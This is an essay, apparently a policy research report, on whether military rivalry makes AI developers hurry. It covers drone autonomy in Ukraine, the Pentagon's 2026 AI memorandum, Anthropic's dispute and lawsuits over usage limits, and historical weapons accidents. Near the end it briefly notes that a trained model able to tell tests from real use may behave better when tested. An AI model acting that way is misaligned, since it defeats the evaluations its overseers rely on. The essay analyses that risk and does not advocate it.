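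The defender can also respond by building decoys, which are much cheaper than submarines. Its crews can choose their routes by tossing coins, which an AI can't predict because it lacks the necessary information. It can disconnect command systems from outside networks. If the oceans did become transparent, it could move submarines into large lakes. Fearon relays a colleague's suggestion of Lake Superior for the United States, Lake Baikal for Russia and Qinghai Lake for China. In an extreme case, a state could hide bombs inside its rival's territory. Concern about a similar threat, American missile defence, already appears to have contributed to Russia's development of Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that bypasses those defences.

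Fearon argues convincingly that no sensible leader could be confident that a first strike would succeed. His argument is less reassuring about the years before countermeasures are ready. He acknowledges that countermeasures take time and bring dangers of their own. For example, a bomb hidden near a foreign port is harder to guard than a missile in a silo. He also accepts that better odds of a successful first strike could matter in a severe crisis, when each side fears that the other is about to attack. Rendall and colleagues add that even unjustified worries could make states quick to use their weapons, and some states might consider automating their launch decisions.

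Leaders' beliefs also affect the AI race. If they accept Fearon's argument that even a state with far better AI could not safely invade a nuclear power, they will expect a smaller military prize for being first. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a smaller prize makes states more willing to pause. If leaders think the oceans might become transparent, they have a reason to want the best AI before their rival gets it. Ocean surveillance is one of the few parts of reconnaissance where fear of a rival with superintelligent AI, and not just better sensors, could drive demand.

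### Does any of this require advanced AI?

Most drone autonomy so far does not use the most advanced AI. Ukrainian companies train small models on small datasets so that the software can run on cheap chips inside drones that are destroyed when they hit their targets. They often start with free, open-source image-recognition programs. The Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine* explains that limited hardware also holds these companies back. A leading language model is far too large for these chips, and a drone doesn't need its knowledge of law or chemistry.

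CSIS finds that Russia adapts open-weight models from Western and Chinese companies rather than competing to build the most advanced AI. Russia plans to raise its national computing capacity to one exaflop, a billion billion calculations a second, by 2030. On paper, about a thousand of the leading AI chips of 2023 could do that, while the biggest American data centres already hold over a hundred thousand. More than half of the AI-related components that investigators recovered from Russian drones came from US-based companies, and most were ordinary commercial electronics. If Russia can field the V2U with such parts, drone warfare gives it little reason to race for superintelligence.

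Drone budgets don't add much pressure either. Ukraine's drone industry produced $6.3 billion worth of equipment in 2025, up 137% in a year, according to KSE Institute's *The Ukrainian Defense Technology Market* (2026). Much of that pays for motors, batteries, cameras and explosives. Ukrainian defence technology companies attracted about $129 million in investment that year, while a leading AI company can raise billions at once, so the sum is small even though AI and software received the largest investments.

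Combat data may attract developers more than Ukrainian money does. Ukraine shares battlefield data with allied countries through a project called Brave1 Dataroom, and Hunder reports that foreign AI companies are eager to get this data and to test their systems. Footage of real tanks under camouflage is hard to get anywhere else. But the footage mainly improves systems that recognise military objects, and it will do little to help a company that wants its model to write better software or do better research.

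The habit of approving autonomous systems could spread from drones to more general AI more easily than data could. An officer who has spent years letting software pick which trucks to attack may be readier to let a general model choose a plan, and a government that has accepted autonomous weapons in one war will find it harder to refuse them in the next. Army Cyber Command already talks of loosening the limits on its AI agents as they learn. This effect is plausible but hard to measure, and experience with drones might even make officers more careful if they have seen the software attack a tractor by mistake. The two kinds of system can also fail in very different ways. A faulty drone may kill the wrong people, but it can't copy itself or deceive its makers. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) classes autonomous weapons as a misuse risk and puts systems that pursue the wrong goals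 in a separate category.

Planning and coordination have the clearest link to advanced AI. They require broad knowledge and take place at headquarters, where computers can be powerful enough to run a large model. KSE Institute recommends that investors support language models that combine drone video, satellite images, sensor readings and intercepted messages into advice for commanders. Tsvok wants one system to recommend decisions at every level, from a single unit to the strategic command, along a 1,200 km front. He expects a "war of operating systems" with Russia within three to five years, and he expects the side whose system has more data and analyses it better to win. Having the second-best model is a greater handicap in that contest than in guiding a drone over the last few hundred metres.

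General models may also help make the weapons. *How AI is fighting in the war in Ukraine* (Poda, 2026) reports Anthropic's finding that Russian operators were handing entire espionage and weapons workflows to AI agents. A drone with a small chip can therefore depend on advanced AI if an agent wrote its software. The case suggests that better coding models would speed up the drone race, but it doesn't show that military demand makes those models improve faster, since companies already have plenty of customers who want software written.

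For now, planning systems give advice and people make the decisions. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, has warned that AI could be leading battlefield decisions as soon as 2027 (Kakissis, 2026, *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war*). That could happen even if humans stay in the process, because a general model can write a fluent explanation for a bad plan, and an officer with a minute to approve it is unlikely to notice that the model misread one intercepted message out of thousands.

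## How military demand reaches AI developers

A few companies build the most advanced AI models, mostly for civilian customers, so a military that wants a better planning system than its enemy's has to get it from a business with other priorities. The US government has tried to influence these businesses through contracts, terms of use, delivery deadlines and threats of exclusion. Officials and companies also cite the race with China as a reason not to regulate AI.

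### What the contracts change

The contracts are small by the industry's standards. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin's ruling in the company's lawsuit against the government. OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's company xAI signed agreements of the same size that summer, for a combined maximum of $800 million. Hegseth has put private investment in American AI at "hundreds of billions" of dollars. Even at $200 billion, the contracts would add only 0.4%, so they give developers little reason to train new models faster.

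The contracts change the product. Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a set of models Anthropic makes for national security customers. In the commercial version of Claude, safeguards monitor for harmful activity and can sometimes intervene. In Claude Gov they only record a risk score for each request, and Anthropic can't see the scores or the requests. This is partly unavoidable, since an intelligence agency can't let a private company read its questions about foreign missiles. But if an agent misbehaves on a classified network, its developer may never find out.

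A company also has to spend a lot of time qualifying for classified work. Anthropic waited 18 months for its Top Secret clearance, and other defence contractors then built Claude into their own products. By 2026, Anthropic therefore had much more to lose than one $200 million agreement.

### "Speed wins"

The Department of War (2026) set out its demands in *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, a memorandum that Hegseth signed on 9 January. It was one of three that he issued that day to put the department's AI work on what Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) calls a "wartime-speed" footing. Hegseth described military AI as a race for the foreseeable future, "and therefore speed wins". He ordered seven projects:

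| Project | Aim |
|---|---|
| Swarm Forge | Have elite units and technology companies try out new ways of fighting with and against AI |
| Agent Network | Develop AI agents for managing battles, from planning a campaign to carrying out strikes |
| Ender's Foundry | Speed up AI-based simulations of combat |
| Open Arsenal | Turn technical intelligence into weapons "in hours not years" |
| Project Grant | Replace static deterrence with "dynamic pressure" |
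| GenAI.mil | Give leading AI models to three million military and civilian staff |
| Enterprise Agents | Work out how to build and deploy agents for office work quickly and securely |

Agent Network and GenAI.mil create the clearest demand for advanced AI, because both need models that can handle almost any subject. Each project had six months to produce a first demonstration. Officials had to report monthly on how fast the projects were deploying their systems, but Hegseth ordered no similar measure of how often those systems failed.

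He also wanted the Pentagon to have the latest models within 30 days of their public release, and made this a "primary procurement criterion". The 30 days start only when a model is released, so a developer could spend three extra months testing it first and still meet the deadline. The rule mainly shortens the Pentagon's own checks. It could still put some pressure on developers, because a company that tests for longer will more often have an older model on sale than its rivals.

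Requirements that stand in the way can go to a monthly "Barrier Removal Board", which can waive any that aren't in a statute. Hegseth's list of possible blockers includes contracting and hiring rules, but also "test and evaluation and certification". Some of these checks probably achieve little, as when one office repeats a security review that another has finished. But Hegseth's only guidance to the board for telling useless checks from useful ones was to weigh risks "as if we were at war".

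*Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, believes the Pentagon has historically used too little AI. It also mentions the Pentagon's plans to put Grok, xAI's model, on classified and unclassified networks. There is a reasonable case for Michael's impatience with slow adoption, since a unit without a good tool for spotting drones may lose soldiers whom the tool would have saved.

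### What "imperfect alignment" might mean

In the memorandum's best-known sentence, Hegseth wrote that moving too slowly is a greater risk than "imperfect alignment", but he didn't define alignment. An AI researcher would take him to mean that the Pentagon should field models even if they sometimes fail to pursue what people intend. But managers also use the word to mean agreement between offices on a plan. Elsewhere in the memorandum, Hegseth used related words only in that sense, as when he told officials to make existing AI guidance consistent with his orders. He may only have meant that officials shouldn't wait for every office to agree.

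The sentence is therefore weaker evidence than it looks that the Pentagon will accept less safety. The order to treat testing as a possible blocker is better evidence, because it doesn't depend on one ambiguous word. The officials who lose their chance to object could include those who test the models, whichever way that word is read.

Even in the technical sense of alignment, people can disagree about whose intentions count. Suppose an officer asks a model to build profiles of a million Americans from data the government may lawfully buy, and the model refuses because its developer trained it to. The developer would call the model well aligned, but the officer would call it defective. Hegseth took the officer's side when he ordered the Pentagon to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications" and gave officials 180 days to start putting "any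 lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

Pentagon officials took the technical problem more seriously when it helped their case against Anthropic. In March 2026 Michael argued that Claude could drift over time or contain hidden biases. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at a hearing in May, one appeals judge worried that the model was "still unpredictable" and another called it a "fundamental black box". Yet the government conceded to Judge Lin that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model. If so, the same worry applies to the models the Pentagon was hurrying to deploy in its place.

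### Rules the board can't waive

Congress had already put some checks into law. The defence authorisation act for 2026, which took effect three weeks before Hegseth's memorandum, requires the Pentagon to develop a common way of assessing AI models and to tell Congress if it waives its directive on autonomous weapons. The act also creates a committee to study the most advanced AI, including how people could keep control of it.

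These checks are modest. The assessment method isn't due until mid-2027, and by then the Pentagon could have gone through several generations of models. Officials can still waive the weapons directive, as long as they report the waiver.

Security approval has probably slowed the Pentagon more. It still takes three to six months, while Hegseth's target is 30 days. Before approving a new version of Claude, cloud companies and the Pentagon test it with prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its answers with those of people and earlier models. But if models keep improving as fast as AISI's cyber tests suggest, waiting months for approval leaves the military using outdated ones. That gives commanders a strong reason to want shorter reviews, even if the reviews are finding real faults.

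### Anthropic's two limits

Anthropic was already deeply involved in military work when the dispute began. The company says that in June 2024 it became the first leading AI company to put its models on the government's classified networks. By January 2026 its terms allowed the Pentagon to use Claude for analysing foreign intelligence and for offensive cyber operations, but they had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

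In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing the use of Claude on GenAI.mil, and the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude wasn't yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake could do. He also thought that AI made new kinds of surveillance possible that existing law didn't address. He offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

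Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that many other vendors had never raised them. He threatened to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk and stop the Pentagon's partners from working with it if the company didn't agree by 5 p.m. on 27 February. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs. He was threatening to treat Anthropic either as a danger to national security or as essential to it.

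Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day, about an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving those that needed to phase it out up to six months. Hegseth then announced the designation and declared that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic. The formal letter, which arrived on 4 March, was much narrower. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) told customers that the letter covered only their use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts.

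Hours after the break, OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon. It accepted the phrase "all lawful purposes" but said that the contract and OpenAI's technical safeguards still ruled out mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. In a leaked message to his staff, Amodei dismissed those safeguards as "safety theater". OpenAI later added more explicit wording on surveillance. The two companies may therefore have disagreed less about the limits than about who should enforce them, but outsiders can't tell without seeing the whole contract.

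OpenAI's agreement shows why it is hard for one developer to hold out alone. The Pentagon already had other willing suppliers when Anthropic refused, although replacing Claude took time. In mid-June the department said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work to other models and would never again be "single-threaded to one AI provider", according to Fortune (2026). (By then one of its own agencies, the NSA, was using Anthropic's Mythos.)

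Exclusion was a far stronger threat than losing a contract. Anthropic estimated that if all the measures took effect, its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients would fall by 50 to 100%, and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. The government offered no evidence against this estimate. A $2 billion loss would be 20 times the original agreement's annual value. A rival watching this would have good reason to avoid the same fight, whatever it thought about autonomous weapons.

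### Why two courts disagreed

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had used two laws. On 27 August 2026, Judge Lin in California ruled for the company on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair chance to respond. The law in her case concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system, and Anthropic didn't fit that description. The company had no way to reach, change or switch off a model once the Pentagon was using it.

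Lin also thought the government wasn't acting as if it really feared sabotage. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a draft contract, writing, "I think we are very close here." Michael had just described Anthropic in a memo as an unacceptable threat to national security. The email suggests officials were using the designation to win a negotiation.

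The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) reached the opposite result on 25 September, by two votes to one. The federal appeals court applied a broader 2018 law, which covers the risk that "any person" will "manipulate" a product so that it fails to work. The majority decided that bad intentions weren't necessary. Their test "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic might have no switch to turn Claude off, but it shapes each new version through training, and the Pentagon couldn't keep using an old version forever.

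That reasoning could apply well beyond Anthropic's terms of use. Developers make models safer largely by training them to refuse some requests. If such training counts as manipulation, a developer whose model refuses a lawful military request could be labeled a supply-chain risk even if its contract puts no limits on military use. A court might not go that far, since this case began with Anthropic refusing a contract term. But a cautious company might still train its military models to refuse less.

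In dissent, Judge Karen Henderson thought Congress had meant deceptive and subversive acts, not limits that a contractor states openly. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would face the same choice between accepting Hegseth's demands and being officially labeled a threat to national security. CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, raises a similar concern about uncertainty for contractors in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

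The Pentagon had a legitimate worry about relying on a supplier that could object to its operations. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty this creates for commanders. Michael said that Anthropic had suggested the Pentagon could call to request exceptions, and nobody would want to do that during a missile attack. Lawfare also accepted that Claude raised concerns about reliability, but found serious legal problems with the government's response. The Pentagon could have addressed those concerns by choosing another supplier, which even Lin agreed it was free to do.

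Both rulings stand for now. The appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law, but the exclusion under the 2018 law remains in force. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that on 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The request was still pending in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably agree to the request, because it has reversed decisions favouring the executive in three major cases since 2018.

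### Companies loosen their own rules

Other developers had already become more open to military work. OpenAI removed its general ban on military uses in January 2024. In February 2025 Google dropped its promise not to build AI for weapons, and two of its executives justified the change by arguing that there was a global competition for leadership in AI and that democracies should win it. These changes affected what customers could do with the models, not how carefully the companies built them.

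Anthropic's policy change was more directly about safety. Since 2023, its Responsible Scaling Policy had committed it to pause development if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. Version 3, published on 24 February 2026, no longer commits Anthropic to pausing if its rivals do not. It separates the steps Anthropic will take alone from those it thinks the whole industry should take, and promises regular public reports on risk. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped, the least careful would set the pace.

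There is little evidence that Hegseth's ultimatum prompted the new policy, although both came on the same day. A company needs more than a few days to rewrite such a policy, and the Pentagon was demanding changes to the terms of use, which are separate. Anthropic also defied Hegseth two days later at the risk of losing billions, which would be odd if it had weakened its policy to please him.

Commercial rivalry explains the change better, since Anthropic's argument follows the logic of the race models. Military competition may have contributed indirectly, because Anthropic complained that governments had been slow to act on AI safety and cared more about competitiveness, a priority American officials justify partly by pointing to China.

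### China as a reason not to regulate

Hegseth opened his memorandum by quoting an executive order that makes it American policy to "sustain and enhance" the country's global dominance in AI. Companies have cited the same goal when asking for lighter rules. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the federal government to protect developers from differing state laws, and it warned about China's progress. Later that year Trump signed an order against state regulation of AI, arguing that American companies had to be free to innovate in order to win. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, thinks talk of a race mainly serves the companies.

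Whether regulation would give China the lead depends on the rule. Suppose the United States is six months ahead and requires an extra month of testing before each release. Every model then comes out a month late, so the lead shrinks once, from six months to five. A rule that slowed the research itself would shrink the lead further every year. People who warn about China often treat both kinds of rule as if they slowed research. They also tend to overlook China's own rules, which require companies to register many AI services before offering them to the public.

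The argument can influence developers even if it is wrong. Without a rule, a company that tests for an extra month delays only its own release, while its competitors sell newer models. A legal requirement would impose the same delay on all of them. Fear of China helps prevent such rules, which leaves careful companies more exposed to commercial pressure.

### Chinese developers and the military

China's official policy of "military-civil fusion" encourages private companies and universities to support the armed forces. Researchers at Georgetown University studied nearly 3,000 AI-related contracts that the Chinese military awarded in 2023 and 2024. State-owned defence companies were the leading suppliers, but many younger private companies also won contracts. So Chinese military demand reaches commercial companies through ordinary contracts, much as American demand does.

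The role of the leading developers is harder to establish. In June 2025 an unnamed American official told Reuters that DeepSeek was willingly helping China's military and intelligence services, and that its name appeared more than 150 times in military procurement records. But DeepSeek publishes its models for anyone to download. A supplier can install one on an army computer without telling the company, so a mention in these records doesn't prove DeepSeek was involved. In 2024, for example, Chinese military researchers described a tool they had built on Llama, an open model from the American company Meta, and Meta said the researchers had no permission to use the model.

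The American official also had a reason to emphasise DeepSeek's military ties, because Washington was trying to restrict China's access to advanced chips. The claim may still be true. Chinese law requires companies to cooperate with intelligence work, and a Chinese developer that objected would have little hope of winning a court case like the one Anthropic won in California. The lack of public disputes in China therefore doesn't show that companies are free from pressure or cooperate willingly.

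None of this shows that the Chinese military has made developers rush. There is no public evidence that it has set deadlines like Hegseth's or demanded that DeepSeek remove a safeguard. It would often not need to demand that, because users can retrain an open model to stop refusing requests, and the developer has no practical way to enforce its terms of use.

Chinese officials could also misjudge American companies. The January memorandum contains an order to put the newest American models on every military network and to treat AI as an arms race. Officials in Beijing who read it might conclude that OpenAI and Google were part of the American war effort, even though most of their customers are civilians. Each government could then use the other's links with industry to justify closer links of its own.

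### Is commercial rivalry the stronger force?

Commercial rivalry probably does more than military demand to make developers hurry. Hegseth himself wrote that "commercial AI innovation" was fuelling the military race. His 30-day rule requires the Pentagon to keep up with release dates that the companies set.

Anthropic's pace after its break with the Pentagon is stronger evidence. It announced Mythos Preview about six weeks later and had followed it with Mythos 5 by June. Losing the Pentagon should have slowed the company down if military customers were a major reason for its speed. The test is imperfect because Anthropic had started work on the first model before the break, kept some government customers and may have hoped to win the Pentagon back. But military demand seems unlikely to be the main thing driving the company.

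The Pentagon's demands have affected the limits on AI use more than the pace of AI development. A bank that dislikes Anthropic's terms can buy from someone else, but it can't order every other bank to stop dealing with the company. The government tried to impose an equivalent ban. It also wanted to use AI for purposes that few private customers would request, such as autonomous weapons.

The two forces reinforce each other. Hegseth could demand unrestricted use because he had several suppliers. If the leading developers had all insisted on the same two limits, he would have had to accept them, do without the best models or try to force the companies to comply. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the appeals court, so some people at rival companies seem to have wanted a common position, but their employers still had a commercial reason to take the work.

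### Testing, secrecy and review

Security agencies can also make developers more careful. They vet companies, test models before using them and insist on protection against spies. A developer that expects Chinese intelligence to try to steal its models may guard them better than it would for a commercial customer. Good protection could reduce the pressure to rush, because a rival that can't copy the leading model will take longer to catch up.

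National security officials can slow an AI company down as well as press it to move faster. The export controls on Mythos 5 slowed one down, and the government's new reviews of models could do the same.

Reviewers may find it hard to be strict, however, when their own government is waiting for the product. They might want three more months to study a model that sometimes hides its mistakes, while commanders want it within 30 days of release and have superiors who measure how quickly they deploy new systems. Annett argues that the American emphasis on decision speed already tends to push international norms aside, and a domestic safety review could face the same pressure.

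Secrecy makes it harder to tell whether the reviews work. Outside researchers can examine a commercial model and publish its faults, so other developers can learn from them. They can't examine a model on a classified network, where Pentagon staff may be the only people who see a failure. Secrecy can also alarm rivals, because a foreign government would see the Pentagon acquiring new models every few months but not the tests that kept some of them out of service.

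## Whether military haste has made technology less safe

There is too little public evidence to show whether haste makes military AI less safe, because armed forces have used advanced AI only briefly and largely in secret. Older weapons have a longer public record, which can help show whether competition made weapons more dangerous to the people who built and used them, as the race models predict. It can also help show whether arms races lead to war, which is a separate question because war could happen even if every weapon worked perfectly.

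### A submarine built to catch up

The Soviet submarine K-19 is one of the clearest cases of haste. In the late 1950s the United States was far ahead in long-range nuclear weapons, and the Soviet leadership wanted submarines to match America's planned Polaris boats, which would carry nuclear missiles. According to Cryptologic Almanac's *The Widowmaker*, a declassified NSA history, the shipyard laid down K-19 in October 1958 and launched it less than six months later. During trials in February 1961, one of its two reactors lost pressure and nobody could explain why. The navy still sent it on a large exercise that June.

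On 4 July a pipe in the cooling system of one of K-19's reactors burst. Engineers had put the pipe where nobody could reach it, so the crew had to improvise another way to cool the reactor while radiation leaked into the submarine. The accident killed eight men and injured about two dozen. The National Interest's *Russia's K-19* reports that the submarine had no backup cooling system because the navy had launched it so quickly. It traces the burst to a drop of hot solder that left a tiny crack in the pipe during construction.

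Rivalry was probably one cause, since the navy was trying to match a particular American weapon and haste would explain the missing backup. InsideHook's *The USSR's First Nuclear Submarine Was Actually A Disaster* relays a similar judgement from the historian Taylor Downing. But a shipyard worker could have dropped solder even without a deadline. K-19 also had a fire in 1972 that killed another two dozen men, long after the navy had rebuilt its reactor system. This suggests that poor safety standards contributed, as well as the early rush.

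The leading side had accidents too. The American submarine Thresher sank in 1963 with 129 people aboard. An account from the U.S. Naval Institute lists inadequate procedures for flooding and loss of reactor power, and an air system that could freeze when the crew needed it to surface. The US Navy responded with SUBSAFE, a much stricter certification programme, and lost no SUBSAFE-certified submarine in the next half-century. The navy became more careful even though competition with the Soviet Union continued for much of that time.

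### Bombers on alert and false alarms

Some nuclear accidents happened because rivalry made a known danger seem worth accepting. In the 1960s the United States kept bombers in the air with hydrogen bombs aboard, so that a surprise attack couldn't destroy them all on the ground. One collided with a tanker aircraft over Palomares, Spain, in 1966, and conventional explosives in two of its bombs went off and scattered plutonium. Another crashed near Thule, Greenland, in 1968, and the flights ended soon afterwards. Neither crash caused a nuclear explosion. Commanders would have had no reason to fly these missions without an enemy to deter, though they hadn't hurried an untested bomb into service.

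Fear of a surprise attack also made false alarms more dangerous. According to Ding (2024) in *Machine Failing*, data from a training tape helped cause American warning computers to report a major Soviet attack in 1979, and the United States began preparing to retaliate. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* cites a count of more than 20,000 initial missile alert conferences at the North American air defence command between 1977 and 1985. Of these, 1,152 went on to a second stage, or about one every three days. None of them ended in a launch, so the people checking the alerts did their job.

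### How Patriot shot down friendly aircraft

The American Patriot air defence system shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On 23 March it misidentified a British Tornado as a missile homing in on its radar, and both crew members died. Less than two weeks later it killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. Between these incidents, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot fired back and destroyed the Patriot battery without hurting anyone.

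The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, found that the radio system for identifying friendly aircraft had performed very poorly, including in many training exercises, and was "puzzled" that nobody had fixed it. Patriot also ran largely automatically, and the Army had trained its operators to trust it. This approach might suit a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq it faced nine enemy ballistic missiles among 41,000 friendly flights. Patriot probably stopped all nine, and the board judged its missile defence a substantial success.

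*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces the automatic mode of the Patriot missile system to Safeguard, an earlier system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where the sky is more crowded and mistakes are more likely. The Army originally told its units not to use automatic mode. That changed after they used it against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991 and were very pleased with the results. Hawley, an Army psychologist who began studying Patriot in the late 1970s, warned in 1992 that the Army was heading for trouble, but it then cut training and used less experienced crews.

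The loss of the F/A-18 shows how little control those crews had. After the Tornado incident, commanders kept the launchers on standby so they could check again before firing. When radar interference created a false missile track, an officer ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The officer only wanted to prepare, but the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for the nonexistent ballistic missile and hit the F/A-18 instead.

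Haste is hard to blame, because the Army had 11 years to act on the warning. Iraq also wasn't close to matching Patriot, so the two were not in a race. Hawley puts more weight on complacency after an apparent success. But Cold War competition helped create the danger. The Army kept the automatic mode partly for conflicts with the Soviet Union, and Ding quotes congressional auditors who found that the Army had pressed ahead with an earlier version although tests "identified major problems". The speed of missiles also limited the role of human judgment, as one would expect from Omohundro's argument. The crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide.

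### Slow programmes can be dangerous too

Ding, a political scientist, thinks the way armed forces buy software explains many accidents that investigators blame on crews. Pentagon programmes have usually followed a "waterfall" sequence, in which officials write the requirements, a contractor designs and builds the software, and its users try it near the end. If they find a display confusing, it is often too late and too expensive to redesign it.

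In 1988 the American warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. The crew reported that the aircraft was descending towards them, although the ship's Aegis combat system correctly showed it climbing. Years earlier Matt Jaffe, an engineer on the Aegis project who had served in combat, had argued for a display of how fast an aircraft was climbing or descending. Without one, operators had to work this out by comparing altitude readings. The 153-page official report referred to the captain more than 70 times but never mentioned the company that developed Aegis.

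The destroyer John S. McCain hit an oil tanker in 2017, killing ten sailors, after its crew lost track of which station was steering the ship. The Navy had announced the contract for its touch-screen controls nine years earlier, so it had time to consult sailors, who turned out to prefer mechanical ones. In another case, a delayed repair led to the deaths of 28 American soldiers in Saudi Arabia in 1991. The Patriot missile defense system's computer tracked missiles less accurately the longer it ran without a restart, and a Scud got through. Specialists had already written a repair, but they gave it low priority because they didn't expect anyone to run the computer for so long.

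Ding contrasts these cases with the evacuation of Kabul in 2021, when the US Air Force planned flights with software from its own development team, Kessel Run. The software began to fail as the number of flights grew, and the team fixed it within 12 hours with help from its users. Releasing software quickly can therefore make it safer if developers use the speed to find and repair faults.

The Kessel Run example only partly supports the Pentagon's current hurry, because the team tried out its changes in a digital test area before using them. A team that skipped this step would lose much of the benefit. The Pentagon's new power to waive testing rules could remove pointless delays, or it could remove the checks that make rapid repair safe. Contractors also need a reason to distinguish between the two. A National Academies report argues that the Pentagon has to fix their incentives before it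 can have software that is both adaptable and dependable.

Ding's evidence that slow programmes can fail is stronger than his evidence that fast ones are safe. His main cases are three accidents and one success, all American. The success was software for an evacuation that lasted 17 days. A fault in that software might have sent a plane to a country that wouldn't accept its passengers, which is much less serious than firing a missile at the plane. He accepts that continuous updates may be a poor way to develop software for nuclear command.

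### Why armed forces might be more careful

Armed forces have strong reasons to want robust equipment, as Scharre pointed out, and they often adopt new technology slowly. Lord and Patt complain in *Compiling Advantage* that planning, testing and delivering a new block of software for the F-35 fighter can take years. The crews of American nuclear submarines and aircraft carriers were at the centre of the Cold War competition, yet researchers have found excellent safety records among them. These crews defer to experienced operators and study their own failures.

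The response to the Patriot shootdowns is an even better example. After the second one, the US Air Force took away Patriot units' authority to fire on their own, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles arrive too quickly for a crew to wait for permission, so Hawley thinks this effectively took Patriot out of the war. Commanders gave up a working defence in the middle of an invasion to avoid killing more of their own pilots. Iraq turned out to fire no more ballistic missiles for Patriot to stop. The commanders could take this risk more easily because they were winning, and a losing army might have kept the system on.

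*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* treats whether wars involving smaller powers speed up or slow down AI adoption as an open question for research. A long war makes delay more harmful and can leave a government short of staff, so the government might adopt AI hastily for intelligence or administrative work. But failure in a war can be devastating, so leaders might instead wait for systems they find reliable and predictable.

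Its argument that war would encourage haste assumes that leaders fear losing the war more than losing control of their AI, and that alignment requires giving up something that matters in war, such as speed or capability. If a well-aligned model were just as good and ready just as soon, a desperate government would gain nothing by choosing a less aligned one. Smaller powers would also need access to models advanced enough to be hard to control. The paper leaves open whether war would add much to the pressure that ordinary competition between AI developers already creates.

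Both reactions can occur in the same war. Russia kept using its V2U drone despite the civilians it killed, while Ukraine has kept a person responsible for each decision to attack. Such differences probably depend partly on who suffers when a weapon fails. The Patriot accidents killed allied aircrew and soon became widely known. Commanders have less reason to hold back a system whose mistakes harm foreign civilians, or one that works well until a rare but serious failure.

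### From submarines to trained models

An inspector who found the crack in K-19's pipe could have told the shipyard what to replace. Software is harder to check because it can fail in more ways. Ding compares an ordinary refrigerator, which breaks down for a few physical reasons such as a gas leak, with a "smart" one that may also stop cooling because its owner changed the wi-fi. A trained model is even harder to fix, because it usually has no single faulty line to correct. Developers can retrain it, but this may change how it behaves elsewhere.

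Rare failures are hard to rule out by testing in any kind of system. Suppose a system fails with probability p each time someone uses it, independently of the other times. It will pass n tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n is about 3/p. Engineers who want to be 95% sure that failures are rarer than p therefore need about 3/p tests without a failure.

The Defense Science Board estimated that Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times during the invasion. If the figure was one million, two shootdowns amount to one for every 500,000 observations. To show beforehand that the rate was lower, the Army would have needed about 1.5 million tests without a mistake. It couldn't have run that many with real aircraft, even without time pressure. AI developers have an advantage because they can test a model on a huge number of simulated cases.

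The calculation only works if the tests resemble real use. On the Aegis test ranges, crews could often work out when a mock attack would come and from which direction, so their success was weak evidence of how they would cope in combat. Trained models create a new version of this problem. Unlike a reactor pipe, a model that can tell a test from real use may behave better in the test, and more testing of the same kind won't reveal the difference.

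The lessons about people probably carry over best. Patriot's operators trusted it because it had worked before, and the Army then gave them less of the training they needed to notice its mistakes. Hawley concludes that an automated weapon with a badly trained crew is fully automated in practice. American rules had long required "positive human control" over such systems, but he found this could mean little more than "a warm body" at the controls. An officer who approves plans from a language model could easily end up in the same position.

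These cases can't show how likely people are to lose control of AI. Another ship could tow K-19 home, commanders could order Patriot crews to stop firing, and none of the machines tended to resist human control. History offers some evidence that rivalry can make accidents more likely, but the claim that an accident could lead to a system nobody can stop needs other evidence.

### Do arms races lead to war?

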